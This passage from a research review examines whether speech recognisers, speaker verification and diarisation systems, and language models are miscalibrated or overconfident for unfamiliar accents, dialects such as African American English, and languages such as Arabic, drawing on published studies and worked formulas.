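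Part of the 58% reduction in ECE also comes from pooling the three bands that make up the range. Within the bands, the reductions were about 10%, 45% and 44%. After the correction, the ECE is 0.036 over the whole range but 0.052, 0.061 and 0.135 in the bands. This can happen only if errors in some bands offset errors of the opposite sign in others, as with the two groups of callers in the clinic example. A developer who corrected confidence over all accents together could likewise get an overall ECE that understates the error within individual accents.

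Noise is an imperfect stand-in for an accent. Noise hides the differences between sounds, so several words become plausible and the recogniser spreads probability over them. An accent can make one word sound like another even in a clear recording. Scott and colleagues found that commercial recognisers' errors were associated with particular vowels, especially for African American speakers. The relevant features included whether a speaker pronounces "cot" and "caught" with different vowels and whether vowels merge before nasal consonants, as when "pen" sounds like "pin". If a speaker's "pen" matches the "pin" in the training data, a recogniser could write "pin" with a high score. The high score is an inference, because the study linked these features to errors and not to confidence.

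Huo and colleagues also removed obvious hallucinations before they counted. A study of accents should keep them, because in tests by Ginjala and colleagues, invented words made up about half of Whisper-large-v3's errors on Indian accents.

### Do low scores still point to the errors?

A recogniser could be overconfident for a group and still give its wrong words lower scores than its right ones, which would help people find the errors. In *Pisets*, Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) tested how well scores separate wrong words from right ones, using seven Russian lectures that they transcribed with Whisper-large-v3. By marking about 5% of the words as uncertain, they caught 35% of the wrong words. Random marking would have caught about 5%, so the scores were useful, but nearly two thirds of the wrong words were left unmarked. Scoring each word by its lowest token score or by the product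 of its token scores worked better than using the mean.

Audio-language models, which take a recording and a written question and answer in text, allow a more extreme test, which is to remove the recording and see what happens to confidence. Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, did this with four open models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. With the recording, the probability of the answer's first token had an average AUROC of 0.740 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.708 for a measure based on disagreement among ten sampled answers. Removing the recording lowered accuracy by 17.8 points and the AUROC of the first-token probability by 0.108. Removing the written question instead lowered them by only 3.5 points and 0.010.

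The models became less certain without the recording, but their uncertainty also became a worse guide to which answers were wrong. A voice that a model handles badly may affect it much as a partly missing recording does. If so, people with such voices would get confidence scores that were lower on average and less informative. However, Grace and Wang did not compare accents, and they measured how well uncertainty ranked answers, not calibration.

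In *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to identify reliable transcripts of children's speech without confidence scores, which they expected to work poorly on noisy and ambiguous recordings. They ran two versions of Whisper, one standard and one fine-tuned on children's speech, on Dutch and English recordings of primary-school children. For reading exercises, they accepted a transcript if both versions produced exactly the text the child was supposed to read. For conversation, both versions had to agree and GPT-5 had to flag nothing odd in the sentence. These rules accepted between 21% and 56% of the material, depending on language and task, and at most 2.6% of the accepted utterances contained an error.

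Some methods sort transcripts without using the recogniser's own scores, but they leave about half the material or more for a person to check. Lathouwers and colleagues did not test Whisper's scores on the same recordings, so their results don't show that the scores fail for children.

### Why a misheard voice could still get high scores

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that could keep a recogniser's confidence high when it mishears someone. They have demonstrated only one of these in accented speech, which is that the recogniser can mistake accented English for another language. They measured that mistake but not the recogniser's confidence.

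The most general reason confidence can stay high when recognition gets worse is that softmax's output depends only on the differences between the raw scores. If three candidates have raw scores of 10, 5 and 5, the first gets a probability of 0.987. If an unfamiliar vowel lowers all three scores by 9, to 1, −4 and −4, the first candidate still gets 0.987. Real scores would not all drop by the same amount, but the example shows that softmax has no output for a sound that matches none of the candidates well.

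Huo and colleagues demonstrated overconfidence of this sort in heavy noise. Jia and Van hamme found that a change of recordings can also make confidence scores less reliable. They trained a recogniser on audiobooks, and its word error rate was 4.6% on other audiobooks and 45.8% on clips from Common Voice. They had also built a small model to produce better confidence scores, but the gap between confidence and accuracy in its worst bin rose from 4.5% on the audiobooks to 19.6% on the clips. All the clips came from speakers with US accents, so the cause was unfamiliar recordings and texts. It is plausible that unfamiliar accents have the same effect, but this is unproven.

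Another possible cause is the decoder's bias towards fluent, standard wording, which can lead it to write what a person was likely to say instead of what they said. For example, children misread more than half of the items in the Dutch reading exercises studied by Lathouwers and colleagues. When the standard version of Whisper produced exactly the printed text, the child had said something else 19.3% of the time. Whisper had no access to the printed text, so in these cases it must have replaced the child's mistake with the expected words. The figure was 2.8% for the version that Lathouwers and colleagues had fine-tuned on Dutch children's speech.

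Ballier and colleagues saw the same tendency in adults' speech. Whisper left out many of the repetitions in English conversation, and it sometimes added text after a speaker had stopped. At the end of one French transcript, it added a promise to see the viewers again soon, which no one had said. Ballier and colleagues suspect that such phrases come from YouTube videos in the training data.

A recogniser could also make confident errors on dialect grammar. If a speaker of African American English (AAE) says "he a pastor", a decoder might write "he's a pastor" and give it a high score because the standard phrase is much more predictable. However, Koenecke and colleagues found that recognisers made about twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers even when the words were identical, and Scott and colleagues also attribute the errors mainly to pronunciation. Wording is therefore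 unlikely to explain most of the errors. It could still explain a large share of the confident ones, but nobody seems to have measured that share.

The best evidence about accents concerns language identification. Unless the user specifies a language, Whisper first predicts one and then writes its transcript in that language. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (Feng, Tan and Pilanci, 2026) found that Whisper-small correctly identified English in 96% of clips with American accents, 81% with Singaporean accents and 63% with Malaysian accents. The much larger Whisper-large-v3 was right 80% of the time on a test of five languages with varied accents. In a small study set in a hotel, a Singaporean guest's English request was transcribed as 13 Malay or Indonesian words, six of them the same word. When Feng and colleagues supplied the language from a better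 detector, Whisper-small's word error rate on the five languages fell from 139% to 32%, and Whisper-large-v3's fell from 40% to 29%.

Bafna and Wiesner (2025), in *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, explain why such mistakes happen, using separate systems that only identify languages. One widely used system recognised English in 87.6% of Common Voice clips with mainstream accents, but only 55.8% of those with second-language accents. It often chose the speaker's first language instead. Dutch accounted for 82.6% of its errors on Dutch-accented English. Bafna and Wiesner then cut recordings into short pieces and reversed the order of the pieces, which destroys the sentences but keeps the sounds. For two of the three systems tested, accuracy hardly changed even when the pieces lasted a quarter of a second. These systems evidently rely on short stretches of sound that reveal an accent,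 and make little use of words.

A wrong choice of language could make the word scores too high for a simple reason. The probability of a word $w$ given a recording $x$ should take account of every language $\ell$ that the speaker might be using:

$$p(w \mid x) = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell \mid x)\, p(w \mid x, \ell)$$

Once Whisper has chosen a language $\hat{\ell}$, its word scores are based on $p(w \mid x, \hat{\ell})$ alone, so they leave out any doubt about the language. Suppose it gives Malay a probability of 0.6 and English 0.4, and then gives a Malay word 0.95 on the assumption that the speech is Malay. The word's score is 0.95, but its overall probability is about 0.57 if it is not also a plausible English word. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Bafna and Wiesner measured word confidence, so this step is also an inference. Liang and colleagues could not have detected this effect in their experiment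 because they supplied the correct language.

Other features of recognisers push scores down. A correct token that did not rank first at its step never gets a high score, and Liang and colleagues found that the correct token ranked lower on average in languages with little training data. If the same is true of unfamiliar dialects, more of the correct words in their transcripts will have low scores. Bondarenko and colleagues point out that a recogniser also divides the probability of a spoken word among its possible spellings and token sequences, such as "cat" and "Cat". This may lower scores more for a dialect without a standard spelling. A recogniser could therefore be underconfident about the words it gets right for a group and overconfident about many of those it gets wrong, and the known mechanisms do not show which effect is larger.

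## What has been found in systems that recognise people by voice?

Researchers have measured calibration accent by accent for speaker verification, in which a system judges whether two recordings come from the same person. No one seems to have done this on any significant scale for speech recognition. Banks use speaker verification to check callers, and forensic examiners use it to compare a suspect's voice with a recording of a crime. The main study, from 2022, found that the systems of the time could still tell speakers apart in less familiar accents, but their scores often overstated the evidence for a match.

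### From two recordings to a decision

A bank that recognises customers by voice first records a sample of each customer's speech, called the enrolment recording, and compares it with the voice on each later call. A neural network turns each recording into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that describes the voice. A second component, the back end, compares the two embeddings and gives a score, which is higher for more similar voices. The simplest back end uses the cosine of the angle between the embeddings as the score.

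A raw score has no fixed meaning, so forensic systems convert it into a likelihood ratio (LR):

$$\text{LR} = \frac{p(\text{score} \mid \text{same speaker})}{p(\text{score} \mid \text{different speakers})}$$

Estimating the two terms of the likelihood ratio requires scores from many pairs of recordings of the same person and many pairs of recordings of different people. In an example from *Assessing the effects of accent-mismatched reference population databases* (Watt, Llamas and colleagues, 2020), a score of 2.5 has a probability of 0.1295 among same-speaker pairs and 0.0175 among different-speaker pairs, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1295/0.0175, or 7.4. Forensic scientists use "calibration" to mean this conversion from a score to a likelihood ratio.

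Multiplying a likelihood ratio by the odds of a match before hearing the voices gives the odds after hearing them, which can be converted to a probability. If one comparison in 20 involves the same speaker, the initial odds are 1 to 19. A ratio of 7.4 raises them to 7.4 to 19, which is a probability of 0.28. This probability is the equivalent of a confidence score in speech recognition. Likelihood ratios are calibrated if a ratio of 7.4 occurs 7.4 times as often among same-speaker pairs as among different-speaker pairs.

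The system accepts a pair as the same speaker if the ratio exceeds a threshold. A false alarm occurs when it accepts two different people, and a miss when it rejects two recordings of one person. At a bank, a false alarm lets in an impostor and a miss locks out a customer. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. If both errors are equally bad and one pair in 20 is a true match, the best threshold is 19, because a pair with a higher ratio is more likely than not to be a match. But 19 is only the best threshold if the ratios are calibrated.

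### Separating calibration from ranking ability

The usual measure of a set of likelihood ratios is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. For $N_s$ same-speaker pairs and $N_d$ different-speaker pairs,

$$C_{\text{llr}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{\text{LR}_i}\right)+\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j=1}^{N_d}\log_2\!\left(1+\text{LR}_j\right)\right]$$

A perfect system has a Cllr of 0, and one that always gives a ratio of 1, and so provides no information, has a Cllr of 1. The penalty grows with the strength of a misleading ratio. For two different speakers, the penalty is 1.6 bits if the ratio is 2 and 6.7 bits if it is 100.

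Cllr reflects both ranking ability and calibration. To separate them, evaluators use the correct answers to adjust the ratios, without changing their order, to give the lowest possible Cllr. This minimum Cllr measures the error from poor ranking. The actual Cllr minus the minimum is the calibration loss.

Suppose a system gives only two likelihood ratios, 9 and 1/9. It gives 9 to 90% of same-speaker pairs and 10% of different-speaker pairs, so its ratios are calibrated, and its Cllr is 0.47. Now suppose that for speakers with another accent every ratio comes out ten times too high, as 90 or 1.1. The order of the pairs is the same, so the minimum Cllr is still 0.47, but the actual Cllr is 0.86 and the calibration loss is 0.39. With a threshold of 19, the system would accept no different-speaker pairs with the first accent but 10% of those with the second.

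Speaker recognition researchers routinely report the log likelihood ratio cost (Cllr). In *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 136 publications on automated likelihood ratio systems and found it in 93% of those on speaker recognition. The values ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98 and depended heavily on the recordings, so a Cllr is informative mainly when compared with others from similar data.

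### Twelve systems and nine accents

Estevez and Ferrer (2022), in *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents*, compared calibration across English accents. They used recordings of men from the US, the UK, Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and India, taken from VoxCeleb, a collection of YouTube clips of more than 7,000 public figures. Nationality is a poor guide to accent, so they listened to the speakers from the last five countries and left out those who sounded close to native. They also left out people who had grown up in more than one country and very noisy recordings.

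This left 159 men, 17 to 19 for each accent. Estevez and Ferrer cut their recordings into pieces of about 16 seconds and paired them within each accent, but never paired two pieces from the same recording. Each accent had 1,400 to 1,800 same-speaker pairs and 30,000 to 43,000 different-speaker pairs.

The 12 systems combined two embedding networks, three back ends and two ways of training the back end. The embedding networks were x-vector, an established design, and ECAPA-TDNN, a newer and more accurate one. The standard back end was probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), which models how embeddings vary between people and between recordings of one person. The second, DPLDA, had the same structure, but its developers trained all its parts together to tell same-speaker pairs from different-speaker pairs. The third, DCAPLDA, also adjusted the conversion from score to likelihood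 ratio according to the length of the speech and an estimate of its conditions.

With the standard back end and ordinary training, Cllr was much worse for French, Italian, Spanish and Indian accents than for US and UK accents, which were the most common in the training data. German and Canadian accents were also scarce in that data, but their Cllr was close to that of US and UK accents, so scarcity alone does not explain the difference. This may be because they share more sounds with US and UK English. Australian speakers did well with x-vector but poorly with ECAPA-TDNN.

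The minimum Cllr varied much less between accents, so most of the deterioration was in calibration. Estevez and Ferrer attribute the remaining differences in ranking ability to which speakers they happened to pick. That is plausible, but the confidence intervals for the minimum Cllr were extremely wide, so a real difference in ranking ability could have gone unnoticed. They gave different-speaker pairs 95% of the weight in Cllr instead of half, partly to bring out the false alarms they had seen in the less familiar accents. Equal weights might have given a smaller contrast between accents.

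Estevez and Ferrer applied one threshold to all speakers, a likelihood ratio of about 19. With x-vector embeddings and the standard back end, the system wrongly accepted 8.63% of different-speaker pairs with Indian accents, about ten times the false alarm rate for US accents. It missed 5.58% of same-speaker pairs with Indian accents.

These two rates are enough to show that the ratios were miscalibrated for Indian accents. Calibrated ratios above 19 would be at least 19 times as common among same-speaker pairs as among different-speaker pairs. The system gave such ratios to 94.42% of same-speaker pairs and 8.63% of different-speaker pairs, so they were only about 11 times as common.

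### Why two strangers can look like a match

The false alarms rose because the system gave higher similarity scores to pairs of different men with Indian accents than to pairs of different Americans. This matters in forensic work, where the alternative to the suspect is usually someone who sounds similar. If the offender and an innocent suspect both have Indian accents, the system is about ten times as likely to call them the same person as it would be if both had US accents. An examiner who reports the likelihood ratio without applying a threshold could give a court an inflated figure.

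Forensic studies suggest a reason for the shift. To calculate a likelihood ratio, an examiner needs a reference population, a set of other speakers used to judge how unusual the two recordings' shared features are. Watt and colleagues tested a commercial system, Nuance Forensics, on 100 young men with standard southern English accents and 60 men from Newcastle, Sunderland and Middlesbrough. The system separated same-speaker from different-speaker pairs whichever reference population they used. But when the reference speakers had a different accent from the speakers being compared, the ratios were less well calibrated, and those for same-speaker pairs were much higher. Features that are ordinary in Sunderland are rare among southern speakers, so sharing them looks like stronger evidence than it is.

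van der Vloed, Jessen and Gfroerer, in *Experiments with Two Forensic Automatic Speaker Comparison Systems*, found a similar shift for languages. The likelihood ratios were generally higher when the reference population spoke a different language from the people being compared.

The back ends in the 2022 study had learned what is typical mainly from US and UK speakers, so they may have treated a shared Indian accent as a sign of shared identity. This is an inference, because Estevez and Ferrer measured the shift but did not test its cause. The English study is also only a partial match. Watt and colleagues describe the shift in same-speaker pairs, whereas the 2022 study found it in different-speaker pairs, where it caused the false alarms. Watt and colleagues also used easier conditions, since both samples of each man came from a single studio recording.

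### Balanced training and its limits

Estevez and Ferrer then retrained the back ends to give each accent equal influence, using nationality as a stand-in for accent. Each nationality with at least 100 training speakers had its own group, and the rest shared one. For the standard back end, they weighted the recordings. For the other two, they put the same number of recordings from each group in every training batch.

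Balancing greatly reduced Cllr for most accents and did not worsen it for the common ones. It worked best with the condition-aware back end, DCAPLDA, whose calibration loss was close to zero in most cases. This back end estimates conditions from the embedding, so it does not need the speaker's accent as an input. The table shows the error rates with x-vector embeddings.

| Back end | Accent | False alarms | Misses |
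|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary training | Indian | 8.63% | 5.58% |
| Condition-aware, balanced training | Indian | 0.51% | 10.8% |
| Condition-aware, balanced training | US | 0.26% | 7.64% |

False alarms for Indian accents fell by a factor of 17, but misses almost doubled. In this test, where one comparison in 20 was a true match, the overall error rate for these accents fell from 8.5% to 1.0%. A bank whose callers are mostly genuine would care more about the misses. It could reduce them by lowering the threshold, and calibrated ratios would let it calculate how far.

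The improvement did not carry over to an accent missing from the training data. When Estevez and Ferrer left Indian speakers out of the balanced training, Cllr for Indian accents was as bad as without balancing. They suspect that training on many more accents would help with unfamiliar ones, but they did not have the data to test this. Balancing therefore seems to correct calibration only for accents that a developer has already collected and labelled. (Other methods adjust the scores after training, which is the subject of a later section.)

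The small number of speakers limits the results more than you would expect from the number of pairs. With 17 to 19 men per accent, there are only 136 to 171 different pairs of people, so a few pairs with similar voices could account for many of the false alarms. The embedding networks had also been trained on VoxCeleb recordings that included the test speakers, though the back ends had not. Estevez and Ferrer think this made the results somewhat optimistic but did not change the pattern. The study included no women because some accent groups had too few.

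Estevez and Ferrer added women in a follow-up, *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems Across Accent and Gender* (2023). They tested two x-vector systems and found that performance on a calibration-sensitive measure was markedly worse for women and for speakers with non-native accents. Both groups were scarce in the training data, and balancing that data again helped them without harming the others.

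### One threshold for everyone

Hutiri and Ding (2022), in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*, studied the same problem by comparing decision thresholds. They took two baseline models from a speaker recognition competition and tested them on VoxCeleb speakers, grouped by gender and nationality. They measured detection cost, a weighted sum of the false alarm and miss rates, with 95% of the weight on false alarms. They found the threshold that minimised this cost for all speakers together, then divided each group's cost at that threshold by its cost at the group's own best threshold. A ratio of 1 means the shared threshold works as well for the group as its own. The ratio averaged 1.37 for women and 1.09 for men.

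The table shows some of the groups for the larger model, on pairs of the same gender and nationality.

| Group | Speakers | Cost, shared threshold | Cost, own threshold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US men | 431 | 0.130 | 0.122 | 1.07 |
| US women | 368 | 0.142 | 0.140 | 1.01 |
| UK men | 127 | 0.148 | 0.140 | 1.06 |
| UK women | 88 | 0.226 | 0.172 | 1.31 |
| Indian men | 15 | 0.190 | 0.144 | 1.32 |
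| Indian women | 11 | 0.400 | 0.318 | 1.26 |
| Norwegian men | 13 | 0.398 | 0.396 | 1.01 |

The averages exaggerate the difference between women and men because they count every group equally, and the largest ratio, 2.65, comes from a group of five Italian women. Across groups of at least ten speakers, the averages are 1.17 for women and 1.08 for men. Among US speakers, who form by far the largest groups, men would gain slightly more than women from a threshold set for their own group.

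The cost at a group's own threshold is more informative, because it reflects how well the model tells that group's voices apart. For Indian men it is 0.144, not far above the 0.122 for US men, so most of their disadvantage came from the shared threshold. This agrees with the result for Indian accents in the 2022 study by Estevez and Ferrer. For Indian women it is 0.318, so the model separated their voices poorly at any threshold. Norwegian men would gain almost nothing from their own threshold. There were so few speakers that these differences could partly reflect the individuals rather than their groups.

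Hutiri and Ding report that Indian women had a false alarm rate 13 times the average and a miss rate about 1.25 times the average. The baseline is probably US men rather than the average, because US men have a value of exactly 1 for both rates and the other large groups all have higher false alarm rates, so the true average must be above 1. On the same scale, UK women had a false alarm rate of 7.9 and a miss rate of 0.6, as one would expect if their scores were too high for the shared threshold.

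### Confidence about who spoke when

Diarisation systems divide a recording by speaker, so that a transcript can show who said what. Plaquet and Bredin (2024), in *On the calibration of powerset speaker diarization models*, trained one on 11 collections of recordings. At each moment the model chooses between silence, one speaker and two speakers at once, and the probability it assigns to that choice is its confidence. On test recordings from the same collections, the expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 4.3%. The ECE was below that on only four of 11 unfamiliar kinds of recording. In one of the worst cases, recordings of meetings, the model was overconfident at every level of confidence and often failed to detect speech.

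Low confidence still helped to identify errors. Plaquet and Bredin examined the two best-calibrated and two worst-calibrated kinds of unfamiliar recording. In all four, the least confident stretches contained more errors than average, though the difference was smaller where calibration was poor. They also retrained the model on small samples of each kind. Choosing the least confident stretches reduced errors about as much as choosing at random, but gave better calibration in almost every case. The recordings differed in setting, such as restaurants and courtrooms, so the results apply to accents only by analogy.

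### Newer systems

Nobody appears to have repeated the accent-by-accent calibration measurements on systems from 2025 and 2026. Newer work mostly reports the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common. Evaluators find that threshold separately for each set of recordings, so the EER measures ranking ability but does not reflect any shift in the scores.

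Accents are still difficult on this measure. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 public systems under 11 kinds of condition. Accent and dialect was the second hardest, with an average EER of 24.8%. Even the leading systems had EERs of 20% to 22% on it, although the best one averaged 10% over all conditions. This casts some doubt on whether ranking ability holds up across accents, but the benchmark does not separate the effect of accent from differences in recording. One system had an EER of 12.0% on dialect recordings from the collection it was trained on, and 28.9% on a collection of English accents from around the world.

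Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *InterBias-SV*, also compare groups by EER without calibrating the scores, and caution that such figures do not assess fairness at a shared threshold. *AMECxSV* (2026) is closer to the 2022 work and proposes using information about the recordings to decide how to calibrate scores when speakers use different languages.

Estevez and Ferrer have since worked on systems that detect voice disorders, where good overall results can hide the same kind of problem. *Beyond Global Metrics* (Estevez, Bonomi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that was right about 83% of the time and seemed to give good probabilities after it was calibrated on all speakers together. But in several of the six groups by age and gender, it did no better than random guessing. It tended to label healthy people over 55 as having a disorder and young people with a disorder as healthy.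 Calibrating each group separately made the system less overconfident.

A lack of suitable data may explain why there is so little new work on accents. VoxCeleb labels speakers only by nationality and binary gender. Common Voice has more detail, but its speakers describe their accents in their own words, and some appear under several identities or share one with someone else. Lin, Šterns and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Disambiguation in Common Voice*, are developing automatic ways to clean up both the accent and identity labels. They then plan to compare accents, but they again list only the EER and other measures that do not test calibration.

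## Are language models more overconfident in some dialects and languages?

Language models are probably more overconfident in dialects and languages that they handle less well, but little evidence tests this directly. Three studies of African American English (AAE) show lower accuracy, harsher ratings or inconsistent labels, but none measured calibration. A comparison of Arabic and English did measure it, but the tests were too different to isolate the effect of language. A test on Indian English found unusually good calibration.

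These studies cover three different situations. Someone may write to a model in a dialect and get answers that are worse than they sound. Someone may ask in another language, which changes the vocabulary, often the script and usually the test questions. Or a company may use a model to label other people's text, for example to decide whether a tweet in African American English is toxic. The company sees the confidence score, but a wrong label harms the person who wrote the tweet. Good calibration in one of these situations doesn't guarantee good calibration in another.

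### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had 11 models from 2024 and 2025 answer six sets of English questions and state how likely their answers were to be right. Stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard material, such as logic puzzles from a law school entrance test. On science trivia and school reading questions, every model except the smallest was underconfident.

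Michael and colleagues varied difficulty without changing the type of question by asking the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached. The models also had to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the real probability came from US life tables. Average confidence rose from 34.2% for a margin of one year to 80.5% for a margin of 20 years, but the real probability rose more, from 9.6% to 92.0%.

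If a dialect lowers accuracy by $\Delta a$, and confidence falls by only a fraction $\beta$ of that amount, the calibration gap grows by

$$\Delta\text{gap} = (1-\beta)\,\Delta a$$

Between the hardest and easiest margins in the life-expectancy test, accuracy changed by 82.4 points and confidence by 46.3, so $\beta$ was about 0.56. If $\beta$ were the same for dialects, a dialect that lowered a model's accuracy by 10 points would make it 4.4 points more overconfident. The effect would be smaller for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. When a question was 10 points harder, their overconfidence rose by about 1.7 points, compared with 7.3 for the other models.

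This is a prediction, and dialect might not work like other kinds of difficulty. In the life-expectancy test, the difficulty is visible in the question, because a one-year margin is obviously harder to hit than a 20-year margin. When a model misreads a phrase in AAE, the question may give no sign of the mistake, so the model's confidence might not fall. Unfamiliar grammar could also lower a model's confidence on questions it interprets correctly, which might make it underconfident.

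Part of the general overconfidence comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this training. On exam questions, the training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points on average, and putting the questions in chat format added another 2.7. The models also gave higher confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from the user, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on how they were asked for their confidence. This is another reason to keep the prompt the same when comparing dialects.

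### Questions in African American English

*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions in standard American English and African American English (AAE). The questions included 2,850 from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and 1,333 logic questions from another collection. A language model rewrote the questions using 11 grammatical features of AAE, without respelling words to imitate pronunciation. AAE speakers rated a sample of the rewritten sentences 8.0 out of 10 for realism on average.

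All seven models were less accurate in AAE. The average drop was 11 points in social science, 10 in the humanities, 7 in science and engineering and 4 in logic. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy in social science fell from 85.3% to 71.1%, so its average confidence would also have to fall by 14.2 points to keep the calibration gap the same.

Dialect may not explain the whole drop. When Zhou and colleagues converted the AAE questions back into standard English, the meaning matched the original in 93.7% of cases, so some rewrites may have lost information. The questions are also public, so a model may have memorised their original wording, and any rewording would remove that advantage.

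The models' explanations were simpler when the question was in AAE. On the Flesch scale, which runs from 0 to 100 with higher scores for easier text, GPT-4's explanations rose from 40.5 to 48.5, and the other six models' scores also rose. Since most users judge a model's confidence from its prose, a change in style could change how far they trust it. But Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy, readability, emotional and social language, and consistency, not calibration, and a simpler explanation does not necessarily sound more confident.

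There is some evidence on how rewording in general affects confidence. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of estimating confidence with 11 models and four sets of factual questions. They kept each question fixed and worded the instructions in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Confidence hardly changed as long as the answers meant the same. The standard deviation of stated confidence across the ten wordings averaged about 0.01 on one set of questions and 0.02 on another.

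Stated confidence also changed little between different answers to the same question. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and compared the most common answer with the rarest. After they adjusted for variation among equivalent answers, stated confidence differed by only 0.03 and 0.07 on the same two sets. With the most responsive methods, the differences were 0.21 and 0.25. In a simulation, they showed that a score based only on the question's difficulty, regardless of the answer, can have an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

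Confidence should stay steady when a new wording leaves accuracy unchanged. But if AAE lowers accuracy and confidence stays the same, overconfidence would rise by the full drop in accuracy, about 11 points for social science questions. The rewording tests can't show whether this happens, because they didn't change the questions themselves. Token scores may also behave differently from stated confidence. In the experiments by Kim and Kang described earlier, token scores for identical answers changed greatly with the preceding text.

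### Labels and ratings for text in AAE

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* examines how six open models label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers behind *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) started with 17,495 tweets in AAE. They used a Gemini model to translate each one into standard English and back into AAE, and kept the 17,479 for which this worked. A change of label could simply mean that the translation had altered the tweet. They therefore considered only tweets that got the same label in both AAE versions, and only if AAE speakers had judged the back-translation natural. Their measure of consistency is

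$$\Pr\left(y_{\text{AAE}} = y_{\text{standard}} \mid y_{\text{AAE}} = y_{\text{back}}\right)$$

where $y$ is the model's label for each version. On this measure, the label changed with the dialect for 13% of tweets with Gemma 3 and 48% with Llama 3.1 70B.

The upper figure probably exaggerates the effect of dialect. The reported agreement rates imply that Llama gave the two AAE versions the same label only about half the time. The same is true of a version of DeepSeek-R1, whose labels changed with the dialect for 42% of tweets. Labels this unstable would change with almost any rewording. The other four models gave both AAE versions the same label more than 90% of the time, and their labels changed with the dialect for 13% to 21% of tweets.

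These disagreement rates are not calibration errors, but they limit how confident a calibrated model could be. If a tweet and its translation mean the same thing, two different labels can't both be right, so when a share $\delta$ of pairs get different labels, average accuracy over both versions is at most $1-\delta/2$, or about 93% for Gemma 3. If Gemma's average confidence on these pairs were 98%, it would be overconfident by at least 5 points. The disagreement rate doesn't show which version has more errors, so the overconfidence could be mainly in AAE, mainly in standard English or in both.

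Confidence scores based on token probabilities could err in the opposite direction. Even after a passage in AAE, all six models assigned a higher probability to a standard English continuation than to one in AAE. Phi-4's perplexity was 123.9 on AAE and 26.7 on standard English. The geometric mean of the token probabilities, a common confidence score, is 1 divided by the perplexity, so it would be about 0.008 for the AAE text and 0.037 for the standard English text. This score may be too low when a model gives or evaluates a correct answer in AAE.

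Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They used 2,019 pairs of tweets, each with the same message in African American English (AAE) and in standard English. The models generally gave the AAE tweets lower ratings for good traits and higher ratings for bad ones, and the difference usually grew when the models rated both tweets side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised difference grew by 52% on average. Fine-tuning a Llama model to rate both versions alike narrowed the difference for some traits and widened it for others.

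Kondapally and colleagues also looked at the probabilities behind the ratings. For a rating $s$ on a given trait, they took the average log ratio over all pairs $t$ in the set $T$:

$$Q = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \log\frac{P_{\text{AAE}}(s \mid t)}{P_{\text{standard}}(s \mid t)}$$

A positive value means that the model was more likely to give that rating to the AAE tweet. With Llama 3.1 8B, $Q$ was 0.62 for a politeness rating of 2 out of 5. If the logarithm is natural, the model was about 1.9 times as likely to give this low rating to AAE tweets. Kondapally and colleagues list this result among the exceptions to the usual stereotypes, but a low politeness rating seems to fit those stereotypes.

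The $Q$ values show that a model can give two tweets the same rating but be more confident in that rating for one dialect. This difference in confidence can't show miscalibration, because there is no correct politeness rating to check the model against.

### Arabic and English medical questions

In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) measured the calibration of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Jais adapted for Arabic from Llama 2. The models answered 2,816 multiple-choice questions in English and 4,927 in Arabic. Confidence was the probability of the chosen option's letter, relative to the other options.

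| Model and language | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 94.8% | +38.7 points | 0.734 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 91.6% | +48.6 points | 0.646 |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 61.1% | +24.2 points | 0.600 |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 61.8% | +31.0 points | 0.579 |

Both models were more overconfident on the Arabic test. Qwen's accuracy was 13.1 points lower there than on the English test, but its confidence was only 3.2 points lower. Jais's accuracy was 6.1 points lower and its confidence slightly higher. When Qwen's confidence was above 0.99, it was right on 65.6% of English questions and 52.0% of Arabic ones. Such scores were common, at 68.9% of English answers and 54.6% of Arabic answers. If a reviewer accepted every answer above 0.99, about a third of the accepted answers would be wrong in English and nearly half in Arabic.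 (How far people rely on a model's confidence in different languages is a matter for the next section.)

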